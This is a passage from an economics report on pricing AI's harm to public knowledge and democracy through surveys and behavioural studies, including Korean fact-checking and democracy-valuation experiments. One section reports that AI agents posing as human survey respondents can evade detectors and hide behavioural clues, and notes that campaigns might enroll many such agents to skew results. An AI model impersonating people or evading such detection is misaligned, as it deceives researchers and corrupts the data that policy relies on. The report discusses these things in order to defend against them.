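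The oil-spill studies show that careful researchers can run such a survey on a national scale. But for the Alaskan spill they had photographs, counts of dead animals, an obvious culprit and a physical remedy that people could picture. A survey about AI's effect on public knowledge would have little of this to show respondents.

### Paying with imaginary money

The most familiar complaint about these surveys is hypothetical bias, the tendency to overstate what one would pay when no real money is involved. In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones, and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues combined 28 studies and found a median ratio of 1.35 and a mean of 2.6, which was higher because a few experiments produced very large gaps. Many of these experiments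 involved ordinary private goods and questions that participants knew would have no consequences, so neither study gives a reliable correction factor for a survey about policy.

Saying yes to an imaginary payment is a cheap way to express approval. Carson and the economist Theodore Groves argued that people have a reason to answer truthfully if their answers may affect policy and they could really have to pay. Suppose a yes vote raises the probability of the policy by Δp. With u(M, Q) as the household's well-being at income M and quality Q, and t as the tax, the expected gain from voting yes is

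Δp × [u(M − t, Q₁) − u(M, Q₀)].

When a yes vote makes the improvement more likely (Δp > 0), a household gains from voting yes only if it values the improvement at more than its cost to the household, t. If Δp is zero, the vote doesn't affect the outcome, so the household can give any answer without consequence. If payment is voluntary, a supporter can vote yes and later refuse to pay.

Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, tested the argument with 220 people in Quebec City. Participants voted on 12 projects to plant trees on farmland, each of which would cost them between C$10 and C$75. In three of the four groups, the votes could lead to real planting and payments, and the researchers carried out three projects. The fourth group paid nothing, but the researchers said they would share the results with policymakers. Its members valued a typical project at about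 C$60, 32% more than the C$45 in the real-payment group with the clearest rules.

Of the 55 people in the imaginary-payment group, 30 thought the authorities would take at least moderate account of their choices. When Vossler and colleagues kept only those 30, they found no statistically significant difference from the groups that paid. A modest difference could easily go undetected in such a small sample. The researchers also didn't assign these beliefs at random, so people who expected to influence policy may have differed in other ways. Still, the result supports telling respondents who commissioned a survey and how officials will use it.

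Another remedy is a "cheap talk" script, which warns people that respondents often exaggerate and asks them to answer as if the money were real. Colombo and colleagues tried one script about exaggeration, another about the limited area that the olive policy would cover, and both together. None had a significant effect compared with an ordinary reminder about household budgets. Asking people to reconsider inconsistent answers worked better. If someone had accepted a worse policy at a price above the most they said they would pay for the best one, the software let them revise the choice. Average willingness to pay fell significantly, though the lower figure is not necessarily more accurate.

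Hypothetical bias is probably worse for civic goods. Few people will believe that their answer could determine how a government handles AI fakes. Many will see the question as a vote on the party that supports the policy, and answer yes or no out of loyalty. Vossler and colleagues warn that their own result may not hold for hotly debated topics on which people have entrenched views or doubt policymakers' motives. The error could then go in either direction, so dividing the answers by a standard factor would not correct it.

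### The price of 2,000 birds and of 200,000

Scope insensitivity became famous through a study that Exxon funded. William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds with nets, so that migrating birds would not land in the oil and die. Different shoppers heard that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

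One explanation is that people picture a single bird covered in oil and name a sum that expresses their sympathy for it. Others may be paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which doesn't grow with the number of birds. Defenders of surveys blamed the design, because the researchers had also told shoppers what share of all the birds would die. Even the largest number was only about 2%, so someone thinking in percentages would have seen little difference.

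Better surveys often do find that people would pay more for a larger benefit. In the *Deepwater Horizon* study, households told about a smaller set of injuries, including oiled marshes and dead birds, would pay $136. Those also told about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals and young sea turtles would pay $153. But researchers have no independent figure for judging whether an extra $17 is enough. In 2012 Desvousges and two colleagues reviewed 109 studies and found that about 36% passed their scope tests, 16% failed and the rest had mixed results.

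Clear quantities, pictures and careful pretesting can help. Researchers can then check whether the problem remains by asking separate groups to value different amounts of the good and comparing their answers, though this test doesn't fix the problem.

Scope insensitivity is likely to be the most damaging bias in surveys about AI's civic harms, because the good being valued has no natural unit. People can imagine ten times as many birds, but a two-point fall in trust looks much like a one-point fall. Someone who would pay $80 to "protect the truth" may offer the same amount for a policy that stops one fake in a thousand. Using a concrete measure, such as the number of days before a reliable verdict, helps, but the survey then measures the value of that service rather than of public trust as a whole.

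### Paying for a gain or accepting a loss

Willingness to accept compensation is usually much higher than willingness to pay. In 2002 John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell compared 45 studies and found an average ratio of about seven. The ratio was about ten for public and other non-market goods and about three for ordinary private goods.

Income limits what people can pay, but that explains little of this gap when the sums are small. Two other causes matter more. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and they demand more to give up something that money cannot easily replace, such as a wild coast, than something it can, such as a mug.

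Exaggeration also widens the gap. Johnston and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein made Wisconsin hunters either real or imaginary offers for their goose-hunting permits. Hunters given imaginary offers asked for about 60% more than hunters given real offers accepted.

The usual remedy is to ask only about willingness to pay, as the NOAA panel advised. This produces steadier answers, but it doesn't suit cases where people had a right to what they lost. Johnston and colleagues would choose the measure to fit the decision, and suggest tax reductions as one realistic way to offer people compensation.

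The gap between what people would pay to protect something and what they would accept as compensation for losing it could be especially wide for civic goods. Most people in a democracy believe they already have a right to an honest election, and nothing they could buy would replace it. Compensation for a less honest election would sound like a bribe, and many would refuse any sum. Researchers would probably have to ask what people would pay for protection instead, which would understate the loss if compensation is the right measure.

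### People who refuse the question

Some people say they would pay nothing for a good even though they value it. They may think the polluter should pay, distrust the agency or object to new taxes. Economists call these protest answers. A 2010 review by Jürgen Meyerhoff and Ulf Liebe found that they made up about 18% of answers on average, though the share varied widely between studies.

Researchers ask people why they refused to pay, then either drop the protest answers or count them as zeros. Suppose the other respondents would pay $50 on average. If 18% of respondents protest, dropping them leaves the mean at $50, while counting them as zeros lowers it to $41. If 40% protest, counting them as zeros lowers it to $30. Johnston and colleagues find no agreed rule for separating protests from true zeros, so they recommend that researchers explain their choice and show how it affects the result.

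This bias causes particular trouble when the good is trust in government and the payment is a tax. People who no longer trust the council have suffered the harm the survey is meant to value, but they are also the most likely to refuse to pay it more. If fakes spread and trust falls further, more people will refuse, so the measured value of restoring trust could fall as the damage grows. Dropping the protest responses doesn't solve this, because it removes the people who have been harmed most.

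A different means of payment might help. OECD's *Contingent valuation method* warns that people's opinion of a good's provider affects what they will pay for it. A survey could separate the service from the council by describing an independent body funded by a small charge on every household's internet bill. But some people would distrust that body too, and the survey would be valuing a slightly different policy.

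### Order and wording

People also give different values to the same thing depending on what they are asked to value first. In 1992 Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked Canadians about better equipment and trained staff for disaster rescue. People who were asked only about this said they would pay $123 on average. Others first valued a broad package of environmental services, then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that share should go to rescue. They gave rescue about $14.

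People who have already committed money to other things have less left, which makes some decline reasonable but can hardly explain a fall of almost nine-tenths. Critics argued that the descriptions were so vague that people were guessing what each category contained.

The OECD recommends presenting a single measure as part of the larger policy it belongs to, so that respondents consider what else they might want. Researchers can also put questions in random order, or show all the options before the first question. Random ordering keeps any single order from deciding the result, but it averages the answers from different orders without showing which is right.

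The sums named in the question also influence people's answers. Someone who has no idea what a fake-checking office is worth may take a proposed $50 as a hint about a reasonable price. Even a carefully fitted average will therefore partly reflect which sums the researcher chose.

With civic goods, people can also pick a side based on the wording. "Removing misinformation" and "restricting political speech" can describe the same policy. Neutral wording helps, but some respondents will still reject the facts in the scenario. Someone who thinks fact-checkers are biased won't believe that an office would identify fakes correctly, and will instead put a value on the biased office they expect. Analysts can identify these people with follow-up questions, but there may be too many to exclude.

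### Are the numbers worth having?

The economist Jerry Hausman, a consultant to Exxon after the Alaskan spill, thinks these faults invalidate the method. In 1994 he and Peter Diamond argued that survey answers express general attitudes, not economic preferences. In 2012, after thousands more studies, Hausman called the method "hopeless". According to the OECD, he focused on hypothetical bias, scope insensitivity and the gap between what people say they would pay and what they would accept as compensation, and concluded that people "invent their answers on the fly". He would rather have no number and leave the judgement to experts.

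Diamond and Hausman also proposed a stricter test than checking whether people will pay more for a larger benefit. In the College Park example, one group would value a cut in the wait from 15 days to eight. A second group would assume it had already received and paid for that cut, and would value a further cut from eight days to one. The two values should add up to roughly what a third group would pay for the whole cut from 15 days to one. In 2015 Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train ran such a test using a survey that leading practitioners had designed, and the values of the parts added up to far more than the value of the whole. If that is common, an analyst can raise the total by dividing a policy into pieces and valuing each one separately.

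Carson and others reply that Hausman reviewed the evidence selectively. They point out that many experiments on hypothetical bias asked questions that participants knew could not affect anything, and the Quebec results suggest that this changes how people answer. Johnston and colleagues add that the adding-up test requires assumptions beyond the basic theory of choice, and that shoppers fail similar tests in real markets, yet economists don't discard market prices for that reason.

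Defenders can also point to evidence from outside the surveys. In 1996 Carson and colleagues collected 83 studies that had valued the same good using both surveys and people's behaviour, and found that the survey values averaged about 0.89 of the behavioural ones. Some researchers have also found that survey answers closely matched the results of actual referendums on local projects. But most of the goods in the 1996 comparison were things people use, such as fishing sites. Nobody can run the same check on pure non-use value, because behaviour doesn't reveal it.

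The reply is persuasive for specific proposals that people understand and could really vote on. It is much weaker for a question such as what a country would pay for a healthier information ecosystem, which doesn't meet most of the conditions that Carson and Johnston consider important. Hausman's alternative also has a weakness, because experts can estimate how many people a policy would protect but have no special knowledge of how much those people value the protection.

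### When the respondent is a chatbot

AI may also damage the surveys that economists would use to value its harms. Most online surveys use panels of volunteers who answer for small payments. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported building an AI agent that could complete surveys by itself. In the abstract, which appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he warns that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a person.

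Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier for an AI agent than staying on a commercial panel, where it would have to keep up a believable identity for months while the company checked its device and compared its behaviour with other members'. They also distinguish such agents from people who get a chatbot to help with their answers. One author works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

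The evidence so far suggests that AI agents rarely answer online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an April 2026 study that checked about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1% as probably not written by a person. It also flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers suspected that the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripts, because they were poor and modern chatbots did better than people on nearly all the study's measures. Prolific funded the study and has not let outsiders test its detection tool.

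More people use chatbots for help. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, compared survey records with chat histories donated by panel members who used ChatGPT every week. Of these members, 68% had used AI on at least one study, but it appeared in only 1% of 712,930 submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. People willing to hand over their histories may cheat less than others. AI use is more common in tasks that require a lot of writing, where *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third.

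The effect on a valuation depends on how the AI answers. If AI agents that always voted yes gave 1% of the answers in the College Park survey, the cautious mean would rise from $45 to $47, a trivial change compared with the other errors. If they gave 16%, it would rise to $70. Random answers at that share would also raise it, to about $54, because half of them would accept even the $200 tax that almost every real household refuses.

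Detecting AI-assisted answers is harder in valuation surveys than in most other surveys. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Guntuku found involved fixed-choice answers, which the platform's detector did not cover, and a vote on a tax is a fixed choice. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested detectors on written answers. The detectors caught simple AI use easily but did little better than chance when an AI agent imitated a whole person. Combining clues from the agents' behaviour improved detection, although an agent with suitable instructions can hide any one clue. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends tracking keystrokes and asking respondents directly about AI use, and found that telling them not to use AI had less effect than other measures.

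People remain a larger source of bad data than bots. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (Association for Psychological Science) describes groups who trade tips on how to get into surveys and pose as residents of other countries for the money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing such respondents generally helps, but that no single method does so reliably. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, suggest running a preliminary study and inviting back only those who gave good answers. That works well for experiments, but a valuation needs a sample that represents everyone who would pay, and careful respondents may differ from the rest.

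Some researchers go further and replace respondents with AI on purpose. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that AI-made samples tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some opinions look almost universal. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study of attitudes to meat substitutes in which such samples reproduced their own results much better than people's. An economist who repeated a valuation with AI-made samples could therefore mistake consistent figures for accurate ones.

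A political dispute could make contamination much worse. Most people who cheat on surveys want the small payment and don't care about the result, but a company or campaign with a stake in AI regulation might care a great deal. Volunteer panels are the easiest to infiltrate because anyone can apply to join. Researchers can instead mail invitations to randomly chosen addresses, a method Johnston and colleagues already associate with high-quality surveys. This prevents an outsider from enrolling a thousand AI agents, although recipients can still ask a chatbot how to vote.

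## What people say reliable information and democracy are worth

Researchers in several countries have asked people to put a money value on fact-checking, a free press or free elections. The answers range from about $9 a year to more than $150,000, partly because the researchers asked about different things and in different ways. None of the surveys described here is about AI.

### A tax for fact-checking in South Korea

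One of the surveys most relevant to AI's harm to public knowledge took place in South Korea in May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Estimating cost of fighting against fake news during catastrophic situations*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2021) used contingent valuation to ask 525 people what they would pay for a public fact-checking system.

Respondents first read five published articles about disasters in Korea, three of which were false, and tried to tell which were true. After answering questions about their news use, they read about a system that would warn people of unreliable news sites and articles during national disasters. Jo and colleagues based it on a browser tool from the French newspaper *Le Monde*. Households would pay for it through an extra annual income tax for five years.

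The researchers used a pilot survey to help choose pairs of sums, and gave each respondent one pair. Some respondents saw the lower sum first, and the higher one only if they accepted. Others saw the higher sum first, and the lower one only if they refused. The researchers asked anyone who turned down the lower sum whether they would pay anything at all, and about 46% of respondents would not. Average willingness to pay was 10,652 won (about $9) a year per household, with a 95% confidence interval of 8,992 to 12,311 won.

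The answers don't look random, since people with higher incomes would pay more, as would people who said fake news had distressed them. People who trusted the news more in a disaster would also pay more, which fits the earlier concern that restoring trust will be valued less in surveys once people have lost it.

The survey valued something much narrower than a healthy information ecosystem. It counted a report as fake news only if it came from a news outlet, was verifiably false and was intended to mislead. That excludes a fabricated picture of a mayor that a stranger posts on Facebook, as well as the accurate but alarming vaccine stories that caused most of the harm in the Facebook study. Every respondent also valued the same system, so the survey doesn't show whether people would have paid more for one that stopped twice as much fake news.

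### What the Korean answers add up to

Jo and colleagues estimated a national total of about 120 billion won a year, but their calculation contains one clear error and probably a second. They started with South Korea's 20.9 million households, removed the 45.9% that refused to pay anything, and multiplied the remaining 11.3 million by the household average of 10,652 won.

Households that would pay nothing should be left out of the household count only if the average also leaves them out. In the invented College Park survey, 27% of households would pay nothing, and one formula gave a mean of $66 that already included them as zeros. The town's total is therefore $66 times all its households. Multiplying by only the other 73% would adjust for the zeros twice.

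Jo and colleagues describe their average as covering only values above zero, which is ambiguous. They cite the economist Bengt Kriström for the method, and his standard formula includes people whose value is zero in the average. If they used that formula, the correct total is 10,652 won times all 20.9 million households, or about 223 billion won a year.

The clear error comes later. Five yearly payments of 120 billion won are worth about 528.5 billion won today at an interest rate of 4.5%. Jo and colleagues then worked out what smaller payment, made every year for ever, would be worth the same:

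528.5 × 0.045 / 1.045 ≈ 22.76 billion won.

The paper gives this as $196 million in both the abstract and the text, but at its own exchange rate of about 1,159 won to the dollar, the sum is $19.6 million.

| Calculation | Won a year | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Paying households only, for five years | 120 billion | $104 million |
| The same value spread over endless payments | 22.76 billion | $19.6 million (printed as $196 million) |
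| All households, for five years | 223 billion | $192 million |

The misprinted figure happens to be close to the total for all households, so a reader who checked only that total could conclude that the paper was right.

These choices matter far more than sampling error, which is about 16% in either direction. The treatment of refusals adds further doubt. Jo and colleagues label everyone who refused to pay a protester, but the questionnaire's possible reasons for refusing included not only already paying enough tax but also seeing no need to prevent fake news, which is a true valuation of zero. If half of those who refused were protesting, dropping them would raise the average from 10,652 to about 13,800 won.

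Korean public bodies planned to spend about 670 million won on two fact-checking projects in 2020, and Jo and colleagues conclude that the government should do more. Even the smallest total in the table is 34 times that budget, so correcting the arithmetic still leaves a large gap. But the system that people valued was different from these projects, and nobody knows how much fake news a bigger budget would have stopped.

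### How much extra income would make up for censorship

Political scientists have mostly used choice experiments to ask about losses instead. For *The value of liberal democracy* (2025), Ferrer, Hernández and colleagues surveyed about 12,900 people in seven countries between May and July 2024. Each person saw five pairs of imaginary countries, chose which country in each pair they would rather live in, and rated both from 0 to 10.

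The countries differed in seven ways. In some, the media could openly criticise the government, while in others the government censored media that were too critical. Elections were either free and fair or not. Four other features covered protests, courts, parliament and whether the government obeyed the law. The seventh was the respondent's own monthly income, which ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average.

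Ferrer and colleagues priced each principle by dividing how much its loss lowered a country's rating by how much doubling the respondent's income would raise it. In Britain, losing free elections lowered the rating by about one point. The published ratio implies that doubling a person's income from the average would raise the rating by about 1.4 points, so an income rise of about 72% would, on average, make up for the loss.

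Ferrer and colleagues call this willingness to pay, but it is closer to willingness to accept, because the money compensates people for a loss. The results for the press and for elections were:

| Country | Income rise to accept media censorship | Income rise to accept losing free elections |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 30% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 38% | 72% |
| Hungary | 39% | 72% |
| Israel | 41% | 90% |
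| Poland | 62% | 96% |
| Spain | 62% | 102% |
| Sweden | 132% | 197% |

According to the paper's introduction, most respondents would want their income to more than double before giving up free elections. Of these averages, only Sweden's and, barely, Spain's are that high.

The Swedish figure for censorship, 132% of the average income, is almost three times the largest income gap people saw. The two countries on the screen could differ by at most 45% of the average income, since one might offer 1.25 times the average and the other 0.8. The British figure is within that range. To get the Swedish figure, the researchers had to assume that each extra krona adds as much to a country's appeal as the one before. If extra income matters less as people get richer, Swedes would want even more than 132%.

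The Swedish figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 201%. It is high mainly because income affected Swedes' ratings less than Britons'. Losing free elections lowered Swedes' ratings by 1.3 points, only slightly more than in Britain, but doubling income raised them by about 0.7 points, half the British effect. The final percentages alone could therefore mislead readers into thinking that Swedes care nearly three times as much about elections.

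Ferrer and colleagues advise caution about the absolute sums, which could have been different if the imaginary countries had also varied in climate, for example. They are more confident in the ranking. Free elections came first in all seven countries, and press freedom came second in four.

The media question has another drawback for an analyst interested in AI, because it concerns a government that silences its critics, whereas fabricated recordings add falsehoods to what people can already hear. If a policy on AI fakes gave officials the power to remove criticism, the value people place on avoiding censorship could even count against it.

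### Losing one principle at a time

Ferrer and colleagues also estimated each respondent's preferences separately and simulated how large a rise in income it would take for a majority to accept a less democratic country. In many of the countries, a majority would accept censorship alone for a 50% rise, and the same was true of restrictions on opposition protests. Majorities in five countries would accept the loss of free elections for a 100% rise, but it would take about 250% in Spain and about 300% in Sweden.

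People wanted a much larger rise to give up several principles together. A British majority would give up all three checks on the government (courts, parliament and the rule of law) only for a rise of about 185%. In Sweden, a majority would abandon all five principles other than free elections only for a rise of about 500%. Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a leader who dismantles democracy one piece at a time is likely to meet less resistance than one who attacks it all at once.

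This is partly because five losses should cost more than one. The simulation builds each package from people's reactions to its separate parts, so it doesn't show whether losing the courts would seem worse to someone who had already lost the press. That matters for AI because many of the feared harms would arrive gradually. An analyst who priced each small loss of trust as though everything else were intact could underestimate the total cost.

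Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues (2026) also report in *Elections Without Constraints?* that people consistently put free and fair elections first but care less about constraints on leaders, especially when the alternative promises prosperity.

### One good, very different prices

Ferrer and colleagues took the idea of including personal income from *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023). Adserà, Arenas and Boix surveyed about 2,000 people in each of three countries in late 2021 and early 2022. To accept a society without free elections, the average respondent wanted an income rise of 168% in Brazil, 236% in France and 219% in the United States.

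The same team repeated the experiment in eight countries in the spring of 2025. This time they used a much wider range of incomes, from about a third of the national average to nearly three times it, and added public safety to the list of features. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026), in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, give several versions of the results, and the abstract and text don't always match the tables. The tables contain these figures for the United States and for China, where the sample was urban:

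| Answers used | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in all eight pairs | 26% | 125% |
| Ratings in all eight pairs | 31% | 110% |
| Choices in the first pair only | 52% | 216% |

The American figure is between three and a half and five times the Chinese one in every row, so the method has little effect on the ratio between the countries, but it does affect the size of both figures. Both were much higher when the researchers used only the first pair that each person saw. Over all eight pairs, income influenced people's choices more and elections influenced them less. Those who favour asking a single question could cite this in support, but the first answers are also less precise, and neither set is clearly the true one.

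Based on ratings, the American figure also fell by half between the two surveys, from 219% to 110%. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Americans may have become less attached to elections, but the researchers had also changed the survey. The later version used a wider range of incomes, which may have drawn more attention to money. It also let people choose a safer society, which gave them one more reason to overlook elections. An analyst who used the earlier figure would value the same good in the same country twice as highly.

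### Why the values don't transfer

Benefit transfer between countries is tempting when so few surveys exist. Analysts usually adjust for income, often with the formula

V_B = V_A × (Y_B / Y_A)^e,

where V_A and V_B are the values in the two places, Y_A and Y_B are their average incomes, and e is the strength of the adjustment. If e is 1, a country with half the income gets half the value.

The 2025 survey offers a way to test this. The table uses its figures from all eight choices, in dollars adjusted for local prices:

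| Country | Average monthly income | Monthly compensation for losing free elections |
|---|---|---|
| China | $1,370 | $361 |
| Argentina | $1,430 | $2,801 |
| United States | $6,000 | $7,501 |
| Singapore | $15,000 | $6,516 |

Applying the American value to China with e set to 1 gives about $1,720 a month, nearly five times what Chinese respondents wanted. For Singapore it gives $18,750, almost three times too much, and for Argentina about $1,790, more than a third too little. No other value of e would fit both China and Argentina, because they have almost the same average income but their values differ by a factor of nearly eight.

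Adserà and colleagues found that a respondent's country accounted for 54% of the explained variation in how strongly people valued free elections, while household income accounted for about 5%. People's feelings about safety and money varied less between countries, so values for those would probably transfer better from one country to another.

Some of the gap between Chinese and American answers may come from the question. Americans were imagining losing elections they already have, but people in China don't choose their national government in free elections, so their answers may be closer to what they would pay to gain them. Some Chinese respondents may also have been wary of praising elections in an online survey.

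The value people place on reliable information probably also varies between countries. People may value protection from fakes very differently in a country where most trust the public broadcaster than in one where most regard all news as propaganda. Nobody has run the Korean survey in enough places to find out, but the results for elections give little reason to expect its $9 figure to hold elsewhere.

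### Safety and health against elections

*Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* (Chu, Williamson and Yeung, 2025) reports choice experiments in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. Many participants would give up elections to avoid living in a dangerous society, but not to become wealthy.

The 2025 survey by Adserà and colleagues found similar results in some countries. The best single predictor of which society people chose was safety in Singapore and free elections in Argentina and the United States. Americans would have accepted up to about 46 more days in every 100 on which people were afraid to walk alone at night to keep free elections, compared with about 15 in China.

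In the 2023 study, French respondents valued public health insurance almost as highly as free elections. They wanted an income rise of 200% to give up the insurance and 236% to give up free elections. Americans wanted only 54% to give up public health insurance.

These comparisons avoid some of the problems with money, because an analyst can report how many frightening nights people would tolerate without assuming what an extra dollar is worth to them. But they still compare large, visible changes. An analyst who knows that people would accept some danger to keep elections still doesn't know how much danger they would accept to have fewer fake recordings in circulation.

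### From $9 to $158,000

The answers are far apart when converted into yearly sums. The average British income in the survey was £3,400 a month, so a 38% rise is about £15,400 a year and a 72% rise is about £29,400. The table gives all the sums in dollars, using the market exchange rate for the Korean sum and adjusting the rest for local prices. The different methods don't change the results enough to affect the comparison.

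| Place and date of survey | What people were valuing | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2020 | Gaining a fact-checking system | $9 per household |
| Urban China, 2025 | Having no free elections | $4,300 per person |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | Government censorship of critical media | $20,400 per person |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | Losing free and fair elections | $38,800 per person |
| Sweden, 2024 | Government censorship of critical media | $66,700 per person |
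| United States, 2025 | Having no free elections | $90,000 per person |
| United States, 2021–22 | Having no free elections | $158,000 per person |

The British value for avoiding censorship is about 2,200 times the Korean value for fact-checking. Counting two adults in each British household would double that ratio. The surveys differ in at least three other ways, so the ratio doesn't show that the British care thousands of times more about reliable information than Koreans do.

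One difference is that Koreans said what they would pay, while the British answers imply how much compensation people would want. For public goods, the compensation people want is usually about ten times what they would pay, which would still leave a factor of about 220 unexplained.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the size of the change. The Korean system would have put warnings, which people could ignore, on unreliable news during a disaster. Censorship would affect what everyone in the country could read about their government every day. Someone could consistently want a very large sum for losing the free press and offer only a small one for a tool that helps people use it.

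The sums that researchers offer also affect the answers. In the British survey, the smallest step between two incomes was 10% of the average, or £340 a month, which over a year is nearly 600 times the average Korean payment. Respondents therefore could not say that a change was worth £10 a year. The Korean survey asked about an addition to people's tax bill, and someone who wanted to pay thousands of dollars could only say yes to the larger sum on offer.

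The highest values also can't be what a society would actually pay. The United States has about 260 million adults, so compensating each with $158,000 a year would take about $41 trillion, well above the $30 trillion the whole economy produces. The answers may still be sincere, since someone can feel that no affordable sum would make up for losing elections, but they are better evidence that people would refuse the exchange than of a price at which they would accept it.

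### Why none of these sums prices a small change

AI's likely effect on public knowledge over a year or two is much smaller than the end of free elections. A few more people might believe a false story about a candidate, or it might take slightly longer to establish whether a recording is genuine. None of these surveys offered respondents changes like these.

The £15,400 a year that avoiding censorship is worth to a British adult can't reliably be scaled down to value smaller harms to the press. Survey respondents saw only two kinds of media, free and censored, so their answers don't show how they would value anything in between. Making the press 1% less useful would not necessarily cost each adult £154 a year. People might hardly mind the first small loss, or they might regard it as the start of something worse and want far more than £154.

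The Korean value has the same problem, even though it is small. AI now features in nearly a quarter of the misinformation that Full Fact checks in Britain, but it doesn't follow that removing AI fakes is worth a quarter of $9. Without a scope test, the analyst can't know whether respondents would have paid $2 or the full $9 to get rid of a quarter of the fake news.

Another approach is to multiply the value of democracy by the probability of losing it. Suppose AI raised the chance that Britain would lose free elections by 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss would be 0.1% of £29,400, or about £29 a year for each adult. But nobody knows the true probability. The method also reverses the reasoning behind the value of a statistical life, which starts from small risks and scales up, whereas the democracy surveys start from a certain loss, and some respondents came close to refusing any sum.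 The calculation also leaves out the harm from badly informed voting in elections that are still free.

Researchers could not solve the problem by adding a small AI-related change to the list of features in the British survey either. The survey's estimate of the value of media freedom has a standard error of about £1,950 a year. To measure something worth £7 a year, roughly the Korean average, with a standard error of £3.50, researchers would have to survey about 700 million people, ten times the population of the United Kingdom. The design works well for losses worth tens of thousands of pounds because an error of £1,950 is tolerable at that scale.

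A survey about AI's effects would need smaller sums and a smaller, clearly described change. Researchers could offer people policies that cost between £5 and £100 a year and differ in how many fabricated recordings reach voters without a label, or in how many days pass before there is a reliable verdict on whether a recording is genuine. They could also include a scope test, which checks whether people would pay more for a larger improvement. The resulting values would be much smaller than those put on democracy itself, but they would concern a choice that a government might face.

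## What people's behaviour shows about the value of reliable information

Revealed preference infers value from choices involving real money, such as a reader paying for a newspaper or a student turning down money to keep an app. It therefore avoids the main weakness of surveys like the Korean one on fact-checking, which is that the payments are hypothetical. But people's choices depend on what they know and what everyone around them is doing, so they can still give a misleading price, as an experiment with college students shows.

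### The price of leaving TikTok

For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023 to put a price on four weeks of TikTok or Instagram. Users first stated the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account while everyone else kept using the app. A computer then drew a random offer. Students whose minimum was below the offer could be picked to leave the app and receive the full offer, while those whose minimum was above it kept the app and got nothing.

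This procedure gives students a reason to answer honestly. Suppose the least a student would accept to leave the app is $50. If she says $80 and the computer offers $60, she misses a payment she would have accepted. If she says $30 and it offers $40, she has to leave for less than the app is worth to her.

In the second question, students said how much they would need to be paid to leave the app if the researchers had also asked all the other participants at their university to leave for money. In the third, they chose between switching off the app for every participant, including themselves, and leaving everyone's account active. Those who preferred to switch it off then said how much money they would pass up to do so, and the others said how much they would need to be paid to accept it.

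The researchers put the same questions to users of map apps, where social pressure should matter much less. Bursztyn and colleagues report these averages for people who used each app:

| What the price covers | TikTok | Instagram | Map apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving while others stay | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Leaving when others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Switching the app off for everyone | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |

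A negative figure means users would pay to have the app switched off. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to quit TikTok on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid an average of $65.

Both answers can be sincere because they compare using the app with different alternatives. Let u(1, X) be a student's well-being with the app and u(0, X) her well-being without it, when a share X of other students use it, and let u(0, 0), her well-being in a world without the app, be zero. The usual measure of value is u(1, X) − u(0, X), which compares using the app with being left out. The value of the app's existence is u(1, X) − u(0, 0). For TikTok the first is $55 and the second is −$24, so u(0, X) must be −$79. A student who uses TikTok is $24 worse off than if it didn't exist, but she stays because she would be $79 worse off if she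 left alone.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. An economist who measured only the $55 would have got both the size and the sign of TikTok's value wrong, because the usual measure treats being left out as a neutral starting point even though the app itself has made being left out unpleasant.

### How firm the reversal is

The result is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. The Instagram average was −$6, but answers varied so widely that an average this close to zero doesn't establish that the true value is negative. The median Instagram user valued keeping the app for everyone at $10.

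The value of map apps also fell, by $32 between the first question and the third, although few people use a map for fear of missing out. If the third question lowered everyone's answers by $32 for some reason unrelated to social pressure, correcting for it would put the average at about +$8 for TikTok and +$26 for Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues rightly take the positive result for maps as evidence that the method doesn't produce negative values by itself, but the method could still exaggerate them. The share of users who preferred the switch-off before any money was mentioned is less exposed to this problem. It was about 60% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram, compared with 26% for maps.

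The third question was also more hypothetical than the first. The researchers told students they would carry out a campus-wide switch-off if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, but no university reached that share. Instagram participants put the chance of a switch-off at 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely gave more negative values, so doubts about whether it would happen probably didn't create the result.

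Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part, and people who love an app are less likely to volunteer to give it up. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

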